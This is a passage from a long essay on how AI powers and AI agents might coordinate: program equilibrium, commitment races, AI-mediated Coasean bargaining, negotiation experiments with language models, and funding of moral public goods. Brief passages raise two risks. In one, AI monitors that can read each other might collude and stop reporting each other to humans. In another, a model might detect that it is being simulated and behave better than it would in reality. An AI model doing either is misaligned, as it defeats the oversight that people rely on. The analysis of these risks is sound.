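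A negarchy, in which the members restrain one another so that none can dominate, would need more than this. Each AI power would have to reveal where its advanced chips were, what its largest computers were running, and whether AI systems were designing their successors without supervision. It could keep its war plans secret, and perhaps its training methods. Each would also need a way to block another's dangerous project, such as the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest or control over a vital part of the chip supply. The switches should not be able to shut down a member's hospitals, power stations or basic defences, because the other members could then use the switches for blackmail.

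The voting rule for halting a project matters too. Suppose four powers inspect a fifth. Each independently detects 80 per cent of real breaches and wrongly reports a breach in 2 per cent of innocent projects. If any one of them can halt a project, they stop 99.8 per cent of real breaches but also halt about 8 per cent of innocent projects. If three have to agree, wrongful halts almost disappear, but about 18 per cent of real breaches continue. Inspectors may also lie. A single hostile power could halt innocent projects under the first rule, and three allies could use the second to keep the others permanently weak.

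Confederations, in which members keep most of their power and create a weak common authority, have often broken up or adopted a stronger central government. Under the Articles of Confederation, the United States Congress could not levy taxes, and every state had to agree to any change in the articles. Rhode Island blocked one proposed import duty and New York blocked another. The states replaced the articles with a much stronger central government in 1789. The German Confederation broke up in 1866, when Prussia and Austria went to war, and Prussia then united most of the members under its own leadership. Switzerland became a federal state in 1848, after a short civil war between its cantons.

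In the bargaining model, if the common authority is weak, members cannot rely on one another's promises, and a change in their relative strength may lead one to leave or take over. If the authority is strong enough to enforce the promises, whoever controls it can demand more. Neither outcome is inevitable, since the Swiss cantons maintained a loose confederation for centuries. AI powers might do better if they could make commitments through programs the others can read, because they could then keep the common authority small. But they might have less time to repair a failing agreement, because a power that left could gain in months the kind of advantage Prussia took decades to build.

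## Cooperation through readable programs and binding commitments

In the bargaining model, a rising power and a declining one may go to war because the rising power cannot bind itself to share its later gains. A commitment is a binding limit on one's own later choices that others can rely on. People usually make commitments through contracts, deposits or laws, which somebody has to enforce. A program can also serve as a commitment if it decides what its owner does and the other parties can read it beforehand.

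### A program that cooperates with its copies

Suppose A and B play a prisoner's dilemma once, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players who choose their actions directly both defect, and each gets a payoff of 1. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), the players instead submit programs, each of which can read the other's text before it cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player would gain by submitting a different one.

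Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. The same holds for A, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, even though the players will never meet again and no court would enforce an agreement between them. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 1 against a program that always defects.

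This works only if A's program determines what A does. If A can overrule the program, or replace it after B has read it, B has no reason to rely on it. The players therefore need a computer they both trust to run the programs, and a way to ensure the programs' decisions take effect.

### Which outcomes programs can sustain

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs. Any outcome that the players can reach by acting independently, with or without randomising, can be a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least the same floor as in repeated games, the worst payoff that the others can force. The program lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and a punishment for each player. Everyone plays the agreed part if all the texts match, but if one player's text differs, the others hold that player to the floor. The players don't need to be patient, because the punishment comes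 in the same round as the offence.

The theorem covers very unequal outcomes. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, if B always cooperates and A cooperates 60 per cent of the time, A earns 3.8 on average and B earns 1.8. B accepts this because any other program would trigger defection and leave B with 1. A could even cooperate only a third of the time, which would give A about 4.3 and B exactly 1.

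In 2010 Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a "commitment folk theorem" for two-player games, in which each player's commitment can depend on the other's and either player may decline to commit. The theorem also covers outcomes that need a joint lottery, such as tossing a coin to decide who goes first. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a commitment device in such models could be a company's bylaws or a country's constitution as well as software.

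### Why exact matching is fragile

Two people who both want to cooperate might write slightly different programs. One might add a space, or write "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Both programs then defect because their texts don't match, and each player gets 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to a war between "incompatible cliques". A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know them all in advance.

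### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its logical system proves only true statements. It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, since each needs a proof about the other. One might expect them to go round in circles, but they cooperate, thanks to a result in logic called Löb's theorem:

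1. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true. The logical system can prove this from the programs' code.
3. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself.
4. So P has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

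The argument depends on what the programs do, so differences in spacing or programming language don't matter. A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works if both programs' limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

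Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell applied these ideas to institutions in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (2022). Governments and companies are partly readable because they publish laws and procedures and employ people whom outsiders can question. Small differences in their rules can have surprising effects. For example, two programs that cooperate unless they find proof that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule might seem friendlier than FairBot's. Löb's theorem applies to defection just as it does to cooperation, so two programs that search for proof of defection will find it.

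Critch and colleagues left open what happens when this trusting rule plays against FairBot's suspicious one. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question with a computer-checked proof. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, so the two must take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit the suspicious program, so it must defect and earn 5, while the trusting program cooperates and earns 0.

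### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run the other program and copy what it does. But if both do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability *e*, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. Each program further up the chain copies this, so both players cooperate.

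A constant defector gets 5 with probability *e* and 1 the rest of the time:

5*e* + 1 × (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*

This is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if *e* is below one half. But *e* has to be smaller to deter a program that defects only some of the time. If *e* is 0.4, a program that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02. With these payoffs, no deviation earns more than 3 if *e* is a third or less. A smaller *e* lowers the payoff from defecting but makes the program take longer to run. At *e* = 0.05, a constant defector earns only 1.2, and two copies of the program run 19 nested simulations on average.

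A player doesn't need to know which of these methods the other has chosen. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines how such programs fare against one another. Suppose one program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the other will too. It easily finds one against the simulating program, because the simulator either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move, so both cooperate.

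Simulation is harder with more players. With three, each program has to simulate two others, and each of those simulates two more, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, let all the programs read the same list of random numbers, which fixes how many layers of simulation they run. Simulating programs can then sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the floor. Cooper and colleagues also proved that without shared randomness, simulation cannot achieve everything that exact matching can.

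### Merging into one agent

At the extreme, agents could merge into a single agent instead of making agreements. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in 2019 that AI systems might coordinate easily this way, with the merged system pursuing a weighted combination of their goals. If the agents have the same beliefs about the world and can use lotteries, any plan that can't be improved for one agent without making another worse off maximises some weighted sum of their goals.

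Suppose A and B have to decide how to use a data centre. Each has a favourite project worth 10 to itself and nothing to the other, and a joint project is worth 7 to each. If A and B merge into one agent that gives A's goal a weight of *w* and B's goal a weight of 1 − *w*, A's favourite scores 10*w*, B's scores 10(1 − *w*) and the joint project scores 7. The merged agent picks the joint project if *w* is between 0.3 and 0.7, and A's favourite if *w* is higher. If each could get 4 without merging, B would refuse any weight for A above 0.7. A and B therefore still have to bargain over the weights, but only once.

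A merger could solve the rising power's problem, because there would no longer be a separate A that could break its promise later. But both sides would have to check that the new agent had the agreed goals, and developers cannot yet give an AI exactly the goals they intend. Either side might also secretly keep a copy of its old self. If all the strongest powers merged, they would form a singleton without any of them conquering the others.

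### Too many equilibria

Like the folk theorem for repeated games, the folk theorem for programs gives no rule for choosing among the equilibria. A program that punishes every deviation can enforce the 3.8–1.8 split as well as it can enforce an equal split. Readable code makes threats as well as promises more believable, because it can show that the program will carry out a punishment even when that leaves its owner worse off.

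Committing first also gives an agent an advantage. Suppose two agents have 10 to divide, and each can either commit to demanding 8 or stay flexible.

| | B commits | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | 1, 1 | 8, 2 |
| **A stays flexible** | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

If B sees that A has committed, B does best to accept 2. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does, perhaps before thinking it through. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, named this the "commitment races" problem in 2019. If both commit without seeing the other's choice, they clash and get 1 each. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits three-quarters of the time, so they clash in 9 cases out of 16 and earn 2.75 each on average, although both could have had 5.

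An agent could protect itself with a readable policy of never giving in to such demands, which would leave A with nothing to gain by committing. But this policy is itself an early commitment, and two agents with different ideas of a fair share could still clash.

The people who deploy AI agents might cause similar trouble through the goals they choose for them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that a negotiator who is less eager to reach a deal often gets better terms. Owners could give their agents whatever preferences help them bargain best, and Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gains from trade.

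### Making failure less costly

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements for people who leave bargaining to agents. These people change their agents' instructions so that, however the agents would have played under the original instructions, no one ends up worse off. They don't have to agree on which outcome is fair.

Suppose the 1–1 outcome in the table is a destructive fight. The owners could agree to replace it with a mild contest that leaves each with 4, and instruct their agents to choose as though a clash would still leave each with 1. The agents then clash as often as before, in 9 cases out of 16, but each owner's average payoff rises from 2.75 to about 4.4. The improvement is safe because neither owner can lose by it, however often the agents clash.

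Each owner would be tempted to cheat by letting an agent act on the real stakes. An agent that expects 4 from a clash should always commit, since it then gets 4 instead of 2 if the other agent commits and 8 instead of 5 if the other stays flexible. If both owners cheat, the agents clash every time and each owner gets 4. So the owners need to be able to read each other's instructions. Safe Pareto improvements also do not settle who should get the larger share when only one agent commits.

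### Coalitions against outsiders

In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by changing programs alone, but two players might both gain by changing together. Suppose three players divide 12 by majority vote. They could take 4 each, but two could form a majority and take 6 each. Without commitments, the excluded player could win over one of the two by offering 7. If the two have submitted programs that cooperate only with each other, neither can accept the offer, and the third player may be excluded permanently. Barasz and colleagues mention work by Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz on stronger equilibria that withstand such joint changes, at least in some games.

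Humans could be the outsiders. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with safety methods in which one AI checks another's work. If the two AIs can read each other well enough to trade favours, they might agree not to report each other. This counts as cooperation in the theory, but it would be collusion against the humans who rely on the checks.

### Experiments with language models

Early tournaments between human-written programs gave little sign that reading code helped. In a 2013 contest where each program could read its opponent's source code, the top three ignored the code and played at random (Glass 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*).

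Language models read code much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models made more mistakes on programs that used randomness.

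Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other. They gave each agent one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, or to do so using deception where that helped. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and each can lower the other's score by taking coins of the other's colour. Each pairing ran ten times, with ten matches per run. Between matches, each agent could read its opponent's last program and write a new one of its own.

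All three types scored best against the honest agents, though the other two exploited them only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which successful types spread. The plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, but in the prisoner's dilemma a population of either honest agents or deceivers could be stable.

These results are limited evidence about program equilibrium. Each match in the prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds, so a program could reward and punish its opponent without reading any code. The programs read code mostly in the first match and later relied mainly on what their opponents had done.

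Glass tested a one-shot choice using strategies written in plain English. One player has 60 units and either shares them equally with the other player or takes them all. A language model reads both players' strategies and works out which choice the first player's strategy requires. Each of the nine strategies played every other in both roles. A strategy called Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, came first. The strategy that always shared came second to last, and the one that always took everything came last.

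Two other strategies near the top differed in how they treated generous players. The "cooperation coalition" takes from anyone who would share with exploiters, including the player who always shares. "Chivalry" punishes anyone who would take from that player. Glass simulated populations from 2,000 random starting mixtures, with strong selection for high payoffs. The coalition's norm prevailed in 79.6 per cent of them, and unconditional sharers almost disappeared. In the other 20.4 per cent, Chivalry's norm prevailed and unconditional sharers survived. The game and the strategies were the same each time, so the starting mixture alone determined which norm prevailed.

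The outcome also depended on the judge, the language model Claude Opus 4.6. When two copies of Mirror meet, their rules are equally consistent with both players sharing or both taking, and the judge chose sharing. Two other models made the same decision in at least 78 of the 81 cases. The judge therefore solved part of the equilibrium selection problem in this experiment, but rival powers would need a judge they both accepted.

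### Can anyone read a neural network?

The programs in the theory are a few lines long, whereas a language model consists of billions of numbers. Hadfield and Koh call the workings of such networks "largely mysterious". Cooper and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove much about what a large network will do. Exact matching is easier, because a computer can quickly check that two files are identical. But two copies of a model may have different instructions and memories, so the players would have to compare those too.

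Partial knowledge of an opponent may be enough for some cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight short programs in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and varied how much each could learn about its opponent. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that this information removed. When programs had to be at least 80 per cent confident before they cooperated, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. The threshold depends on the programs chosen, but the result suggests a small change in what agents can learn about each other could make a large difference to whether they cooperate. Language models may also respond to simple cues, since *Do LLMs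 Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce them to cooperate.

Simulation doesn't require anyone to understand the network, but each side would have to let the other run its model, perhaps on a secure computer that neither controls. A model might also detect that it is in a simulation and behave better than it would in reality. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always change their behaviour without changing what the other observes, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Simulation can therefore support cooperation only if the model cannot distinguish it from reality.

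Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment suggests that a neural network need not be readable itself if it writes a short program that others can read and that controls the decision in question. For example, two companies' agents could submit programs that release a payment only when the other side releases its data. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* points out that agents able to both share private information and make commitments can reach more efficient equilibria. An agent might reveal its costs or strength only to a program committed to not exploiting them.

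Commitment through readable programs works best for narrow decisions that a computer can carry out. A short program can control a payment, but a promise not to attack next year is credible only if the program controls every weapon and AI system that the promiser might use, including hidden ones. Rival powers would still need inspectors to look for hidden weapons and systems.

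## Private bargaining by AI representatives in place of public rules

A program that releases a payment once the other side does its part could handle many everyday bargains. If AI agents could strike such bargains cheaply for everyone, people might privately settle some conflicts that governments now settle with rules. These conflicts usually involve an externality, an effect of one party's action on another that no price or agreement covers, such as a factory's smoke. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that bargaining could deal with externalities, and economists have disputed the idea ever since (Medema, *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, 2020).

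### A polluter and a neighbour

Suppose a factory earns $50 a day from a smoky furnace, and the smoke damages the laundry next door. The table shows what happens if the damage is $80 a day and if it is $30.

| Daily damage | Laundry has a right to clean air | Factory has a right to pollute |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | The furnace stops and nobody pays | The laundry pays the factory $50 to $80, and the furnace stops |
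| $30 | The factory pays the laundry $30 to $50, and the furnace runs | The furnace runs and nobody pays |

In each row, the furnace does the same thing whoever holds the right, which determines only who pays. The Coase theorem generalises this result to say that the parties reach an efficient outcome if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. A ban on smoke would be efficient in the first row and wasteful in the second, and a regulator may not know which row applies. But if the smoke drifts over ten thousand homes, finding the residents and negotiating with them may cost more than the furnace is worth, so governments usually set a rule instead.

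### Krier's proposal

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) argues that AI could remove most of this cost. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, imagines everyone having an agent that learns their preferences and bargains with millions of other agents.

In one example, the agent for a family whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel trucks that enter the street. If the residents together ask $4 and a detour costs the delivery company $3, the truck takes the detour. If the detour costs $6, the company pays the $4. When a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the other agents immediately drop their prices.

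A developer who wants to put up an ugly building would have to find a price that every homeowner accepts. Homeowners could pool their agents in a bargaining club. Each would privately enter the lowest payment they would take, and software would turn the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

To deter people from holding out for absurd sums, Krier suggests a tax on self-declared prices. At a rate of 1 per cent, an owner who values a house at $10 million to block a project would pay $100,000 a year, compared with $4,000 for an owner who declares $400,000. A group that blocks a project would also have to compensate those who lose by it, such as people who pay higher rents.

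Krier would use prices to settle commercial matters such as delivery routes, and equal votes to settle questions of community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. The developer's building could count as either, so someone would first have to decide which questions to settle by price.

The state would still run the courts, enforce contracts and forbid things that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen.

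### What neither side will reveal

Easier communication doesn't give either side a reason to tell the truth. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an object. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other. Ideally, the two would trade whenever the buyer's value is higher. The paper proves that no bargaining procedure achieves this if both sides are free to refuse and no outsider subsidises them, because the seller gains by overstating their value and the buyer by understating theirs.

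In one simple procedure, the buyer and seller each name a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If *s* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.7, the seller asks for about 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they miss a trade worth 0.2. They trade only if *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4, and no other procedure yields larger gains on average.

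*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) compares this with fixing the price at a half. The table adds a broker who controls all trade and maximises profit, a case Myerson and Satterthwaite also solved.

| Procedure | When they trade | Share of worthwhile trades made | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Buyer's value is higher | 100% | 100% |
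| Best feasible | Buyer's value is higher by 1/4 or more | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Seller's value is below 1/2 and buyer's is above | 50% | 75% |
| Profit-maximising broker | Buyer's value is higher by 1/2 or more | 25% | 50% |

The best procedure misses many trades, but only those with the smallest gains. A company that owned the only platform where agents could meet would be in the broker's position, and in this example its control would reduce the total gains from trade by more than the hidden information does.

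Other distributions of values can produce larger losses. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the values are independent, the best procedure always secures at least half the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Losses are much smaller in large markets. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by the economist Preston McAfee that gives many buyers and sellers a reason to be honest and loses at most one trade, the one with the least to gain. Agents could therefore lose a much larger share of the possible gains in a dispute between two neighbours over a fence than in a market for thousands of similar parking spaces.

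Krier suggests cryptography to keep people's preferences private, but it wouldn't stop them from misreporting those preferences. Agents that the other side can inspect might help more, because the theorem assumes that neither side can check the other's value. Even so, inspecting an agent reveals only what its principal told it, and a homeowner could give their agent an inflated minimum.

### When everyone has a veto

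Suppose a developer offers every homeowner $80,000, and the least each owner would accept is equally likely to be anywhere from nothing to $100,000. The average minimum is $50,000, so in a large group the total offer is far more than the sum of the owners' minimums. But each owner has a 20 per cent chance of wanting more than $80,000. Ten owners would all accept about 11 per cent of the time, and fifty owners about once in 70,000 times.

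The developer could instead ask for each owner's minimum and pay exactly that. Then everyone would exaggerate, since in a large group one person's exaggeration is unlikely to ruin the deal. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. If everyone has to agree and people's private values are independent, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows, however fast its members negotiate.

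Krier thinks a bargaining club would solve the problem because every member gets the same price, so a member who exaggerates can only block the deal. But exaggerating can also raise the price. If no member is to lose from the deal, the common price must be at least the highest minimum that any member would accept. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 60, and the developer can pay 210 in total. The price is 60 each. If the third owner claims to need 70, the developer can still afford the deal, and that owner gets 10 more.

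The tax on declared prices and the duty to compensate should work better because they make the veto expensive. But someone must have the power to collect the tax from people who never agreed to it, so Krier's remedy for holdouts brings back part of the compulsion that bargaining was meant to replace. The tax would also fall heavily on an owner who truly values a house far above its market price.

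### When people can stay out

People can also gain by not bargaining. In a 2000 model by Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson, people first decide separately whether to take part, and those who take part then bargain without friction.

Suppose six households live beside a noisy road. A barrier would cost 12 and be worth 5 to each household, or 30 in total. Any three could build it for 4 each and still gain, but a household that stays out while three others build gets the full 5 without paying. If all six follow the same strategy and participants split the cost equally, in equilibrium each joins with a probability of about 23 per cent, and at least three join only about one time in seven.

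*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports an experiment based on this model, in which groups of people fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, especially when the groups were larger. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen found that, in their model, two parties who are free to write any contract always reach an efficient outcome, while three or more may fail to if participation is voluntary. Three or more parties can avoid free-riding if they do not own the right to all their own actions, which is roughly the position of taxpayers.

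Bargaining can also leave out parties whose agreement is needed. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate too much because some of the harm falls on other firms. AI agents could bargain with each firm on behalf of its workers, which would reduce the excess automation but not eliminate it. Eliminating it would require the firms to bargain with one another, and the model includes no way to hold a coalition of all firms together.

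### Rulers and starting wealth

Suppose a ruler collects 20 a year from a monopoly that costs the citizens 50. The citizens could offer the ruler 30 a year to abolish it, and both sides would gain. But a ruler who answers to no court can take the money and then restore the monopoly. Acemoglu identified this commitment problem, and Krier concedes that it would remain even if agents coordinated perfectly. He replies that public records of agents' deals would make theft more visible and that automated audits would catch corruption. Both would help where voters, judges or rivals can punish the ruler, but they would do little against a ruler who controls the police. Detailed records of what people own and value might even help such a ruler decide what to take.

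Starting wealth creates a different problem. When one side is poor, who holds the right can change the outcome, whereas in the factory example it determined only who paid. Suppose a family would want $200 a month to put up with diesel fumes but can afford only $20 a month to be rid of them. Avoiding their street would cost a delivery company $60 a month. If the family has a right to clean air, the trucks go another way, because the company won't pay $200. If the company has a right to use the street, the trucks keep coming, because the family can't pay $60.

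Krier accepts that the choice of starting rights is political. He would begin with the rights that existing law recognises and leave changes to democratic politics. He also proposes public vouchers so that poorer people have capable agents, and perhaps a basic allocation of computing credits for everyone. He points out that the agents of 10,000 residents could almost instantly form a coalition against a polluting factory.

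These measures would reduce inequality in skill and organisation. They would do less about inequality in money, since poor people who need cash may still accept a low price even when they bargain as a coalition. Equal votes answer the objection, but only on questions a community has decided to put to a vote.

### What economists expect

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce the effort and expense of searching, negotiating and writing contracts. An agent could find the cheapest phone contract for its owner's habits, or bargain with many landlords at once, months before a move.

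Agents could also make better market designs practical. In the deferred acceptance algorithm, applicants apply to their first choice, employers provisionally keep the best applicants so far, and rejected applicants apply to their next choice. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. Participants must rank their options, which is tedious with thousands of jobs, but an agent could produce a ranking from a description of its owner's preferences.

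Low transaction costs also cause congestion. When AI can write a tailored application for almost nothing, employers receive too many to judge properly. One reader of Krier's essay objected that some transaction costs are useful because an application that took effort shows real interest. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to restore some of these costs, for example by charging for posts.

Sellers may also respond by making their prices harder to compare. The internet largely didn't eliminate price differences between sellers, though many economists had predicted it would. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare open.

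Much depends on who controls the agents. A shopper might bring their own agent or use one provided by the platform, which may steer them towards what the platform wants to sell. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild warns that platforms could keep their power by restricting which agents may talk to each other. Rothschild also argues that researchers should compare agents with the people they would replace, not with an ideal. This applies to the theorems too, since hidden values, vetoes and free-riding limit human bargainers just as much.

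### What trials show

The most realistic trial so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, the project gave each of 69 employees $100 and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. The agents interviewed their owners, then bought and sold without consulting them again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Of the participants who were asked, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

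Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market, and in two of them it randomly gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with the weaker model. People rated the fairness of their deals almost identically whichever model they had, so those who lost out mostly didn't notice. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and strangers with more at stake might behave less kindly.

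In two larger experiments, models negotiated knowing only their own valuation of the good. One of these, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), covered 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. When a deal could benefit both sides, the models reached one in 86 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and its role. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 captured 77 per cent of the gains by opening at about three times its own minimum price and then making concessions. As a buyer, it also pushed weaker sellers into losses. When no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 in 11.5 per cent of cases.

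Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which only the buyer knew the demand for the product. The agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and secured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains before counting delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and under the experiment's assumptions the delay cost 21 to 34 per cent of the gains. Agents that exchange offers in seconds would lose much less to delay. In 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side, but the strongest never did.

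The split of the gains depended partly on which company made the model. When models bargained against themselves, buyers got 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. The patience written into the agents' instructions mattered even more. An owner can therefore get better terms by making an agent act more patient than the owner is, a kind of manipulation that Hadfield and Koh feared would become a race.

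High agreement rates do not refute the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, because the values in these experiments were not evenly spread from 0 to 1 and some agents accepted losses, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The trials also mostly concern deals between one buyer and one seller, where theory is most favourable to bargaining, and don't test deals among a whole street of residents with vetoes.

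Other results suggest that agents can introduce new distortions. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), shopping agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never the third, which would reward sellers for speed rather than quality. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) let agents write their own contracts and found that they did poorly when the parties' positions were unequal. Better models may fix both faults, since neither follows from the structure of the market.

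### Paying together for moral goods

A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that a very rich society could spend most of its wealth on such goods if many people shared power and could coordinate.

Suppose a million people each control the resources of a distant galaxy. Each values spending on a private project 1,000 times as much as equal spending on a good that everyone values. Acting alone, each chooses the private project. But if they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as one person could buy, and is 1,000 times better off by their own standards. The agreement benefits them only if the number of participants exceeds the ratio between the two values, so it would fail with 500 people.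 A sole ruler has nobody to make such an agreement with.

Forethought's main model has $100 trillion to spend and people who value private projects five billion times as much as the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly everything | Nothing |
| 10 billion equals, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
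| 10 billion equals who coordinate | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

The last row is hard to reach because each person would like the others to pay. Krier hopes that agents will eventually be able to fund national public goods by bargaining. Forethought began with a similar hope for voluntary contracts but became sceptical.

Suppose people can sign a contract that commits each signer to pay $1 towards shared spending, but only if 90 per cent of them sign. Signing benefits a person only if their signature is the deciding one. If 1,000 people each value a dollar of shared spending at one cent, success would be worth $9 to each of them, but the contract takes effect only a third of the time in the equilibrium that Forethought calculates. If 100 million people each value a shared dollar at a thousandth of a cent, success would be worth $900 to each, but the chance that the contract takes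 effect is about one in 100,000.

If a contract to fund a public good requires everyone's signature, each signature is decisive, but a single refusal is enough to block the contract. People who could alter their own values might even stop caring about the public good to avoid being asked to pay for it. Forethought hasn't ruled out a better contract, perhaps one with several rounds. For now, it favours spreading power widely under governments that can tax, and warns against a world of millions of independent communities that nobody can force to contribute.

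Forethought also suggests why even a sole ruler might fund shared goods. The universe may contain vast numbers of agents who reason as the ruler does. If the ruler funds something they all value, that is evidence that many of them are doing the same, which could make the choice worthwhile. This would appeal only to a ruler who counts such evidence as a reason to act, even though the agents cannot affect one another.

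The case for spreading power also depends on what people want. If they spend a fixed share of their income on moral causes whatever the price, as many seem to do today, neither coordination nor equality changes the total. If private wants are easily satisfied, spreading power can reduce that total. Suppose there are 100 units to spend, and each person keeps one unit for private use and gives the rest to the shared good. A single ruler would give 99 units, while ten people with equal shares would give 90 in total. People might also agree to fund something harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers, and better coordination would then make the outcome worse.

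## Central planning, markets and the size of firms

Krier's bargaining agents would leave decisions with the people they affect and connect those people through prices. AI could also bring what everybody knows to a central office that decides for all of them. Economists have argued for more than a century about whether such an office could run an economy well, and the answer to much the same question determines how large a company can grow.

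### The socialist calculation debate

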